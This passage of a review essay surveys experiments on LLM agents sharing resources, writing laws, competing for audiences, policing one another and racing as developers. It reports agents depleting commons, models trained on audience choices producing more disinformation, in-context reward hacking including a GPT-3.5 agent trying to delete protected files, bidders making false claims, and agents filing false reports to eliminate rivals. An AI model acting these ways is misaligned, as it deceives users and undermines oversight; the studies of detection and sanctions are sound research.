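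Piatti and colleagues also had agents consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did, by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The resource then lasted significantly longer. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable amount, so they didn't have to calculate it. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. This suggests that the smaller models needed help with the calculation at least as much as with the moral principle.

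### How newer models do

The outcome depends heavily on the version of the game. In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, played a version of the fishery game in which they could talk. When fish were plentiful and the agents could not make laws, the lake and at least one agent lasted the full year in 72.5% of runs.

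A newer model can still do badly without communication. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B and no discussion, and the resource lasted for only 26.5% of the 12 rounds on average (46.5% in the fishery). They also tried three methods that make each agent predict what the others will do. One lowered the average to 16%, while the other two raised it to 32% and 47%. The researchers argue that the prediction becomes a reason to harvest first, as the arithmetic above would suggest, but only the method that lowered the average fits this explanation well. A different prompt, asking each agent to work out a division of the resource and take only its own share, raised the average to 85%.

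*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) seems more encouraging. Four equal agents shared a pool of \$120 that doubled each round, again without talking. GPT-5, o3 and three of the other four models in the main results sustained the pool in every run. However, the game is much easier than GovSim. Each \$3 an agent takes earns it 1 point, but each \$3 left in the pool immediately gives all four agents 0.75 points, so an agent gains only 0.25 points by taking the money instead of leaving it. GPT-4o-mini never failed in this game, although Curvo and colleagues had found that it did poorly in GovSim. Part of the apparent progress therefore probably comes from the payoffs.

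### Four agents and one energy reserve

These simulations show whether a resource survived, but not whether selfish agents who understood the rules would have preserved it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) calculated how such agents would behave and compared that with what the models did.

Four agents each manage a site with 7.25 kWh of spare electricity by day and a demand of 10 kWh at night. An agent can store its surplus in its own battery, which leaves it 2.75 kWh short each night. The group's total shortfall is 11 kWh. The agents can request energy from a shared reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. They can also add energy to the reserve, or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand each. If the reserve can't meet all the requests, every agent gets the same fraction of what it requested, and expensive grid power covers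 the rest.

The reserve refills each day like a fish stock. If it holds $S$ kWh, the refill is

$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{60}\right),$$

which is greatest when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is empty. Heavy use also slightly reduces its capacity. The researchers varied scarcity by changing only $r$, so that the greatest possible refill was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. The first two cover the group's demand of 11, and the other two do not.

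The scarcity was mild. At the tightest setting, the group had to find 1.83 kWh a night elsewhere, or just under half a kilowatt-hour per agent. Each agent could have covered its share by switching off about a sixth of its flexible demand.

Four copies of the same model played 24 rounds in each run, with ten runs per setting. The table gives the *reserve gap*, the average amount by which the reserve fell short of half full, as a fraction of the half-full level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

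| Agents | Refill up to 13.75 | Up to 11 | Up to 10 | Up to 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Selfish optimisers, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish optimisers, discount factor 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| Selfish optimisers, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

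At the tightest setting, the reserve was effectively empty before the end of 29 of 30 runs. The average round in which this happened ranged from 14 for Grok to 20 for GPT. At least 93% of the grid power the agents had to import came in the second half of the run.

The researchers calculated two benchmarks using the same equations. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four agents to maximise their combined payoff. This policy keeps the reserve at least half full in all four settings, so the agents could have avoided the depletion. In the second, each agent chooses the policy that maximises its own payoff given what the others do. These selfish optimisers, as the table labels them, also preserve the reserve when the discount factor is 0.94 or more. Rational depletion occurs at 0.90, where they drain the reserve under scarcity.

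Selfish optimisers do better here than the two countries in the fish war, partly because the optimisers' interests conflict less. A country always gains from a larger catch, but an electricity user gains nothing from taking more than it needs that night.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that self-interest alone didn't cause the depletion and that the models behaved like impatient optimisers. Grok's gaps match those of optimisers with a discount factor of about 0.90. Gemini's match a slightly higher one, below 0.91, and GPT's match one between 0.91 and 0.92. The researchers stress that these are comparisons, not estimates of how the models weigh the future.

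### Impatience or missing information

A much simpler rule explains Grok's results just as well. If each agent covers its full demand every night regardless of the reserve, the experiment's equations give gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce settings, the same as for optimisers with a discount factor of 0.90. At that discount factor, the optimisers evidently don't hold back at all, and less patient ones would behave the same way. In another test, with a faster refill and higher demand, Grok's gap was 0.717. The simple rule gives about 0.72, while optimisers with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.193. Grok's agents therefore seem to have ignored the reserve until it ran out, while those running on GPT and Gemini held back somewhat, but too little.

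The same rule keeps the reserve at least half full in the two settings without scarcity, so the good results there don't show that the agents were conserving anything.

Grok's agents cut back once the reserve was empty. At the tightest setting, they imported only 28 kWh from the grid over the whole run, so they must have switched off roughly 80 kWh of flexible demand. Switching off about 45 kWh, spread evenly over the run, would have kept the reserve healthy and avoided the imports.

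The instructions partly support the claim that the agents were impatient. They told each agent to maintain its own supply "for as long as the run lasts" and to keep useful charge in its battery for later rounds. They also warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would reduce its future capacity. They did not tell the agents to care less about later rounds.

But the agents were not told how many rounds there would be. An agent that expects about ten more rounds should behave much like one with a discount factor of 0.90, while a discount factor of 0.94 corresponds to about 17 rounds. Their apparent impatience could therefore reflect a reasonable guess that the run would be short. The run actually lasted 24 rounds, and the reserve was already below half by rounds 5 to 7, so agents that expected a run of that length had good reason to save.

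The agents also knew much less than the optimisers. They saw the current level of the reserve and the next refill, but no earlier levels and no record of what anyone, including themselves, had taken. An agent that found 22 kWh in the reserve couldn't tell whether the level was rising or falling. It could have multiplied its own needs by four to estimate the group's total and compared that with the refill, but only by assuming that the other three had the same needs.

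Worse, the prompt's description of the refill was misleading. It read "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", and left out that the refill shrinks again as the reserve empties. An agent that took this literally might expect the refill to rise steadily from zero at 60 kWh to 9.17 at 30 and keep rising below that. It would conclude that the refill reaches 11 kWh when the reserve holds 24, enough to cover everyone's full demand indefinitely. Even a perfectly patient agent with that belief would draw the reserve down. The optimisers, by contrast, chose their policies using the true equation.

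The benchmark also rests on assumptions that the agents never saw. It counts a kilowatt-hour of grid power as twice as bad as one of switched-off demand, and it restricts each optimiser to one fixed policy for all time. An optimiser that could switch off its flexible demand after a collapse would lose only half as much from an empty reserve as one that had to import power, so it would have less reason to protect the reserve. The threshold of 0.94 is therefore only a rough guide.

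At the tightest setting, more reasoning cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but made no significant difference for GPT (0.463) or Grok (0.581). Gemini's improvement suggests that its agents had enough information to do much better and had failed to use it.

The experiment therefore shows that the depletion was avoidable and hurt the agents themselves, but not that they were impatient. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that limited planning, a partial understanding of the refill or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. The misleading description seems at least as plausible an explanation as impatience. Repeating the experiment with an accurate description and a record of past reserve levels would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

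### When one agent has power over the pool

Borah's experiment gives cleaner evidence of short-sightedness, because its agents knew the payoff formula, the growth rule, the history and the number of rounds left. It included a game among equals and three games in which one agent moved last, after seeing what the other three had taken. In the first of these, the last agent was a "boss" who could take up to \$30, the same limit as everyone else. In the second, it was a "king" who could take everything that remained. In the third, the king also told the others the size of the pool and could lie about it.

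Averaged over eleven models, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie. With GPT-5, all runs survived under a boss, but under a king none did and the pool lasted fewer than four rounds on average.

This was usually bad for the king too. If all four agents take \$15, the king earns 20 points and the pool recovers fully, so the king can earn 240 points over the game. If the other three take \$15 each and the king takes the remaining \$75, it earns 25 points once. In GPT-5's games with a king, the four agents together earned 185 points on average. When they were equals, they earned 925, or about 231 each, so the king would have done better as an equal even if it had received all 185 points.

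The models could mostly identify the sustainable choice when asked, but this evidently didn't ensure that they would make it in the game. In a separate test, all six models in the main comparison chose the sustainable plan over immediate extraction at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable catch in every question of another test, yet its kings took nearly everything in the first round.

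A few kings behaved as a patient, selfish agent should. In the GPT-4o and o3 runs that Borah describes in detail, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. Depleting the pool was rational at that point because there were no later rounds to preserve it for.

### When agents write the laws

Rehm asked whether agents could solve such problems by governing themselves. Five agents share the GovSim fishery, and each needs 7 tons per round to survive. An agent that falls short uses its savings and drops out for good once they are gone. Each round, the agents can propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and usually shows voters the effects. Laws that win a majority stay in force and can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings or expel members.

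The five agents together need 35 tons per round. Under abundance, the lake can supply 50 tons. In the second setting, the lake's capacity shrinks and the supply falls to 32.5 tons, but early surpluses can just cover the shortfall. In the third, "fatal" setting, the supply falls to 28 tons, enough for only four agents. The table shows the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. Each figure covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models.

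| Setting | No laws | Laws by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough fish | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |
| Fatal scarcity, extended reasoning | not tested | 27.5% |
| Fatal scarcity, treasury of 100 tons | not tested | 27.5% |

The gain of 22.5 percentage points under abundance is promising but uncertain. It is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.211). Catch limits address the ordinary problem of overfishing, where every agent can gain from a rule that binds them all. They were the most common proposal, and voters passed 35% of them.

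Under fatal scarcity, a catch limit can't feed everyone. The agents often proposed expelling members, but across the three settings they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named someone to be expelled. Each voter had a good reason to protect itself. Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, voted for expulsion proposals it had written 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, and 3% of the time when it named the proposer.

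Many of the proposals would also have expelled more agents than was necessary to sustain the rest in the long run. A full lake could still feed four agents, but under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills that named an agent would have expelled at least two at once. Only one of those 91 passed.

The wording of the ballot also mattered. Rehm varied when the same expulsion law took effect. Voters approved it 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would be expelled immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview named no one. Two thirds of the explanations for votes on the delayed version mentioned the removal, so oversight alone doesn't explain the difference. In this case of constraint adaptation, the group passed a rule more readily when it couldn't yet see whom the rule would hurt.

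The last two rows of the table show the same survival rate, but the groups survived in different ways. Rehm's measure counts a run as a success if nobody starved, even if the group expelled some members. All 11 groups that succeeded with extended reasoning expelled members, whereas ten of the 11 that succeeded with the treasury kept all five. The treasury holds enough to cover a shortfall of 7 tons for 14 rounds, so it removes the scarcity if the agents agree to share it, but most groups failed to do so.

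### Learning norms without knowing the payoffs

Rehm's agents knew how much they needed and how the lake's fish stock grew. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) left the payoffs out of the prompt, so agents had to learn from results. Each agent chose how hard to fish, saw how a few others had done, and could give up some of its own payoff to punish one of them. The group then proposed and voted on a norm written in ordinary language. A run ended when the fish ran out, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

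The agents began with either altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish ones. When fish grew slowly, groups of larger models lasted longer with altruistic norms, while groups of smaller models collapsed early with either kind. When fish grew quickly, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit because they adjusted their norms as conditions changed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups stayed close to their early norms and lasted about 30 rounds. Restraint therefore helps only if agents also learn how much of it the resource requires.

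To see what helped, the researchers removed parts of the system. Groups that could neither vote nor see how others had done lasted 16 rounds on average. Seeing others' results alone raised this only to 18, but voting alone raised it to 27. Voting worked especially well for groups that began with selfish norms, which lasted 38 rounds. Imitation probably helped less because the agent that catches the most this week looks the most successful, even if it is depleting the lake.

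The study provides less evidence about punishment. When the researchers stopped punishment partway through, cooperation collapsed faster, but they ran that test with simple programmed agents, not language models.

### Hundreds of agents

Most of these groups had four or five members. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups by having models write each strategy once, first in words and then as code. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies for users who wanted to benefit the group and 512 for selfish users. The strategies then played in groups of up to 256. In the shared-resource game, each player harvested either moderately or at twice that rate for 20 rounds, and saw only how many others had harvested moderately.

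Players in larger groups get less feedback from their own choices. If one of four players harvests at the double rate while the others harvest moderately, a full stock falls to 84% in the next round. In a group of 64, it falls only to 99%. The player doubles its harvest for that round in both cases, but in the larger group its choice barely reduces the stock available to it later.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude chosen by someone who had earned more. In the shared-resource game, groups of four reached 91% on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%), while groups of 64 reached 15%. The share of users who asked their model to act for the group's benefit ended at 56% in the small groups and 19% in the large ones.

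The models also differed in how well their cooperative strategies scaled. When every user asked for a strategy that would benefit the group, those written by Claude and GPT did well at every group size, but Gemini's reached only 50% in groups of 64. Gemini's had done well in groups of four with any mix of users, so a developer who tested only small groups would have missed this failure.

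## AI agents competing for an audience, and the reporting systems meant to police them

Agents that write advertisements, campaign statements or social media posts compete for attention. Their feedback is a count of sales, votes or clicks, which measures how appealing a message was but not whether it was true. If false claims are even slightly more appealing than accurate ones, any process that repeats whatever worked will spread them, even though nobody asked for them.

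Suppose 2% of a model's sales pitches contain an invented detail, and such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. Its developer generates pitches in pairs, keeps the winner of each pair and retrains the model to write like the winners. If a share $f$ of all pitches contain an invented detail, the share among the winners is

$$f^2 + 2f(1-f)\times 0.6 = f(1.2-0.2f).$$

While $f$ is small, each round therefore raises it by about a fifth, and after ten rounds 11% of the pitches contain an invented detail. Strategies spread in the same way in the replicator models, where agents copied whoever was earning more.

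### Training on sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on an audience's choices. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time. One training method used only the messages that the majority preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

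The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for several kinds of harm. The table shows the results of training with text feedback.

| Setting | Model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
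| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

Each row takes the gain and the harm from the same training run. For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs figures from different runs, so its pairs differ from those here. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose from 23% to 25% for Llama and from 27% to 30% for Qwen, and that encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts rose slightly for both. Across both training methods, harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training.

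The evidence is weakest for sales. GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama model's pitches three times and flagged between 1.8% and 2.5% of them, so a rise to 2.6% could be noise. Deception can't explain much of the trained model's success, because it won about 6 percentage points more comparisons than an even split, while misrepresentation rose by only a third of a point. Most of what it learned about selling was presumably harmless. Real people also preferred the trained model's descriptions, in 520 of 925 cases.

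The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, populism and misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 19% and 18%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The increase in populism is therefore the best supported of these effects.

Buyers and voters bear most of this harm because they get worse information, but the competitors may not gain much. If two sellers divide a fixed number of customers and both train their models this way, each still ends up with about half the customers. Neither can safely stop alone, because it would lose sales to the other.

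Developers can block some of this training. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election content. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or engagement.

### Feedback without training

A model's behavior can also drift while its weights stay the same, because it receives the results of its earlier attempts and adjusts its output to improve on them. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues described this in 2024 and called it *in-context reward hacking*. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 revise tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In another task, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to finish its job.

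Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment and measured the share of runs in which toxicity tended to rise. With no underlying trend, that share should be about half. It was 55% for GPT-3.5, 76% for GPT-4, 69% for Qwen2.5-72B and 85% for Llama-3.1-405B.

They then added competition by showing every agent the most engaging tweet from the previous round. Toxicity rose in 69% of GPT-4's runs and 50% of GPT-3.5's, no worse than without competition. In this task, the feedback loop seems to have been enough to cause the harm, and competition did not measurably increase it.

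GPT-4's figure fell from 76% to 37% when the model listed a few safety rules before acting, then generated several drafts and chose among them. Engagement held up, but the method is expensive. On a separate set of tasks, a version that worked well used about five times as many calls to the model. The agent's owner pays for those calls, while much of the benefit goes to the people who read the tweets.

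Competition plays a more direct role in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Two agents bid for a contract, and a client, played by GPT-4o, chose between them without seeing their actual abilities. After a session, an agent could rewrite its own instructions based on what had happened. In the version that permitted deception, one Qwen agent's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after a single rewrite, and its bids contained more false claims. Even agents whose instructions didn't mention deception made at least one false claim in 84% or more of single-round sessions, so these models often exaggerated without having learned to do so through competition.

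Agents may drift towards worse answers without seeing feedback. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents' answers became shorter and less accurate although nobody had told the agents how payment worked or how well they had done. If the market keeps the agents that happen to cut corners, the population changes without any agent learning anything.

### Letting agents report one another

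AI agents don't necessarily police each other unprompted, though platforms could ask them to. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied 40 days of activity on Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. Of 6.7 million comments, only 1,084 received a downvote. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) report that adversarial posts on Moltbook drew six times as much engagement as ordinary ones.

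Moltbook's agents regularly download a checklist from the platform and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that hard limits, such as a cap on how often agents may post, changed behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. A reporting system for such agents therefore probably needs to include an explicit instruction to report.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested systems of this kind in three simulated environments, each with rules adapted from a real policy:

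- In the social media market, 16 to 64 agents each advertise a product. Sixty-four simulated users vote for their favourite post, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. The rules come from Meta's advertising standards.
- In the chatbot market, two agents at a time answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use.
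- In the fishery, adapted from GovSim, 4 to 20 agents share a lake. The rules come from the United Nations' code of conduct for responsible fisheries.

Each run lasted 15 rounds. Any agent could report any other for breaking the rules, and if the system removed an agent, it earned nothing from then on. In the chatbot market, agents filed so few reports in early trials that the researchers added a reminder to consider whether the last opponent had broken a rule.

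Half the agents in every run were compliant and half were not. The researchers made some of the non-compliant agents by *fine-tuning* models, or training them further, on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these markets. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave much more widely. They prompted the other non-compliant agents to win at all costs, and some versions of the prompt also encouraged them to misuse the reports.

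The simplest rule removed any agent that was reported. The fine-tuned non-compliant agents broke the environments' rules more often than the compliant ones, as expected, but in the two markets they also filed many false reports against competitors, so the rule removed compliant agents almost as fast as non-compliant ones. Some non-compliant agents wrote in their reasoning that a report would get rid of a competitor, although their training had not covered reporting. A different base model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much the same way.

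People in laboratory experiments also sometimes punish those who contribute most, but they have to pay to do so. Here an agent gave up nothing by filing a report, and the report could eliminate its target. The adaptive-punishment model left out this kind of abuse.

The agents seem to have treated removing competitors as generally useful without working out how much they would gain. If 16 agents share 64 votes, removing one rival raises the average from 4 votes to 4.27. If 64 agents share them, the average rises only from 1 to 1.016. Yet agents made false reports at about the same rate in both group sizes. In the chatbot market, removing a rival doesn't raise an agent's expected number of wins unless that rival is stronger than average, though it may improve the agent's place on the leaderboard.

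### Why reports were accurate in the fishery

In the fishery, the fine-tuned non-compliant agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, because the agent that breaks the rules is usually the one that takes the most fish from the others. In the two markets, a competitor that follows the rules takes customers just as a dishonest one does, so a false report can be as useful as a true one.

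The lake can replace at most 225 fish per round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents, but an agent may catch up to 100. Removing an agent that catches 100 saves nearly half of the lake's maximum growth, compared with about 5% for an agent that catches 11. An agent that cares only about its own catch therefore has good reason to report the heaviest fisher, much as a Valencia farmer has good reason to stop a neighbour from keeping the water too long.

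Better information may also have helped. Agents in the fishery saw how much everyone had caught, while those in the social media market saw only the most popular posts. But incentives and information did not guarantee honesty. In the same fishery, agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt then compared four better rules. All of them use a verifier, a very small language model that reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reason for the report. The first rule removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. This blocks many false reports, but the platform has to run the verifier on every report, and an agent whose report fails can file another one in the next round.

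The second rule also removes any reporter whose report fails the check. In principle this deters false reports, but it punishes reporters for honest mistakes, and for the verifier's mistakes, as harshly as for deliberate abuse.

The third rule keeps a reliability score for each agent. If the verifier has confirmed $v$ of an agent's reports and rejected $f$, the score is

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}.$$

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and the verifier runs a check only when that total reaches 2/3, so one report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. If that report is rejected, the agent's score falls to 1/2, and its next report triggers a check only if another agent reports the same target. After each check, the accused agent's total returns to zero and the reporters' scores change.

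An agent can get around this by mixing true and false reports. As long as fewer than a third of its reports are false, its score eventually stays above 2/3, and each report still triggers a check.

The fourth rule makes each false report count for more than the last. The first counts as 3 rejections, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on, which gives

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+\tfrac{3}{2}f(f+1)}.$$

The table shows the score after several false reports and how many confirmed reports the agent would need to get back to 2/3.

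| False reports | Ordinary score | Confirmed reports to recover | Escalating score | Confirmed reports to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.04 | 90 |

An agent that files 300 reports and keeps its score at or above 2/3 throughout can include 100 false reports under the ordinary score, but only nine under the escalating score. But honest reporters also lose influence when the verifier wrongly rejects their reports. One such error halves a new agent's score, which then takes six confirmed reports to restore.

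### Error rates and costs

A good rule removes many violators and few compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of each group removed over the 15 rounds and combined the two shares into a score. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The table gives the scores for fine-tuned agents and for agents prompted only to win at all costs.

| Rule | Social media, fine-tuned | Social media, prompted | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Chatbots, prompted | Fishery, fine-tuned | Fishery, prompted |
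|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.97 | 1.10 | 2.18 | 3.14 | 0.81 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 3.38 | 1.89 | 5.07 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| Check, and remove failed reporters | 1.95 | 1.73 | 0.72 | 3.87 | 4.23 | 1.62 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 3.26 | 1.41 | 3.35 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Escalating reliability score | 2.76 | 3.25 | 2.39 | 3.93 | 4.47 | 1.91 |

The researchers report that their best rule wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as the simplest rule when both removed the same share of violators. No rule was best in all 12 combinations of environment and agent type, but the escalating score ranked first or second in 11 of them. Its lowest result was 1.77.

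Removing failed reporters worked very well against agents explicitly instructed to misuse reports. It scored 6.83 in the chatbot market, compared with 1.83 for the escalating score, because those agents filed so many false reports that they soon eliminated themselves. Against fine-tuned agents in the same market, removal did worse than chance. A platform that doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect would be safer with the escalating score.

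Small differences in the table mean little. The escalating score's result for fine-tuned agents in the social media market was 2.76 with eight runs per setting, but 3.40 when the researchers tested it again with four.

In 8 of the 12 combinations, the escalating score needed less checking than the rule that checks every report. Across all 12, it needed between 0.63 and 1.71 times as much checking as that rule, with an average of 0.99, so it saved almost nothing overall. In the fishery, it needed more checking for three of the four types of agent.

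### How far the results carry over

Ye and Steinhardt used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge which agents had actually broken a rule, but it missed many violations. When they checked a sample of agents with a more expensive AI judge, it found violations by 13% of those GPT-5-mini had cleared in the social media market, 28% in the chatbot market and 37% in the fishery. The researchers conclude that their figures for violations are conservative. However, the same errors make false reports look more common than they were, because accurate reports of violations that GPT-5-mini missed were counted as false. The main result is therefore most secure in the social media market, where the judges disagreed least and some agents wrote openly about their motives.

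GPT-5-mini also read the agents' private reasoning, while the verifier that decided on removals saw only their actions. The verifier may therefore have been unable to detect some of the violations that went unpunished.

The simulations provide little evidence about deterrence, because agents saw who had been removed but weren't told whether their own reports had passed the check. An agent could lose nearly all its influence without finding out, so the reliability scores worked mainly by limiting the damage that false reports could do. Agents that knew their scores might file fewer false reports, or they might learn to file just enough true ones to keep their scores up.

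The users who voted were simulated too, and real customers could punish a false claim by returning the product or warning others. The performance scores measure only which agents the rules removed, not whether users saw fewer misleading posts.

Half the agents in every population were non-compliant, so Ye and Steinhardt's rules remain untested with a smaller or larger share. In a system that relied on agents' ratings of each other, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) found that false ratings did almost no harm while dishonest raters were a minority. As dishonest raters approached half of the population, the system wrongly flagged nearly every honest agent they rated. Ye and Steinhardt's verifier gives some protection against this, because several unreliable agents can trigger a check but can't decide its result.

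No agent joined during a run either. On a real platform, an agent with a ruined score could return under a new name and start again at 2/3, so escalating penalties work only if new identities are hard to get. The 15 rounds also gave the agents little time to adapt. Unlike El and Zou, Ye and Steinhardt didn't train their agents on the rewards earned in these markets. If developers did, training would reinforce any false report that helped an agent win, along with its advertisements.

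## AI developers racing one another

The companies that build AI agents compete too, and may cut back their safety tests to keep up with one another. If a carelessly built system caused a disaster, it would harm the companies and everyone else.

### A race in which the winner sets the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this worry. Each of $n$ teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team's AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$ and otherwise succeeds.

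A team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures its hostility to rivals. At $e=0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is high, differences in skill are large, so skill matters a lot and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose two teams with hostility $e=1$ know each other's skill, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win with a level just under 0.5, and it prefers a nearly 50% chance of success to none. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, where the follower could overtake it only by giving up all precautions. The leader still wins, as it would if both teams were completely safe, but the chance of disaster is now 70%. In general, a leader with a lead of $\Delta$ settles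 at $s=\Delta/e$, or at 1 if that is smaller, so halving the hostility here raises the leader's safety level to 0.6.

Now suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. The cut also makes success less likely in the $1/n$ of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance at

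$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

again with a maximum of 1. Two hostile teams with $\mu=1$ both choose 0.5. Each wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 0.25. With full safety it would have been 0.5.

If each team knows only its own skill $x$, it chooses $s=x/(en-e+1)$, so weaker teams take larger risks. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas.

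| Teams | Hostility $e$ | Importance of skill $\mu$ | Nobody knows any skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Less hostility ($e$) and a greater role for skill ($\mu$) never increase the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but not always. For example, when $e=0.5$, $\mu=8$ and each team knows only its own skill, the risk falls from 1.2% with two teams to 0.1% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

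Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when no team knows anything. A team that knows a rival is close behind can see that cutting safety would change the result, which it couldn't tell without that knowledge. Full knowledge is usually worst, although it can be safer than private knowledge when neither hostility nor skill matters much.

This result is about knowledge of rivals' *skill*. Teams in the model can't promise to take precautions and let others check, so the result isn't evidence against inspections, which might let teams make believable agreements. The model also has only one race, so teams can't punish a rival later. Real developers release one AI system after another, which gives them chances to respond to each other unless one release is powerful enough to end the competition.

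### Sanctions and the danger of over-regulation

*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) describes a race with many steps. Safe development costs more and takes longer at each step, and developers copy whichever approach earns more. A later version of the model, in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), adds sanctions and rewards.

A simplified version, in which only the final prize counts, shows what sanctions can do. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. When two safe developers compete, each wins half the races. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one and finishes 1.5 races in the time a safe developer takes to finish one, but a disaster may wipe out its gains. The table gives a developer's average payoff over the time one safe race takes.

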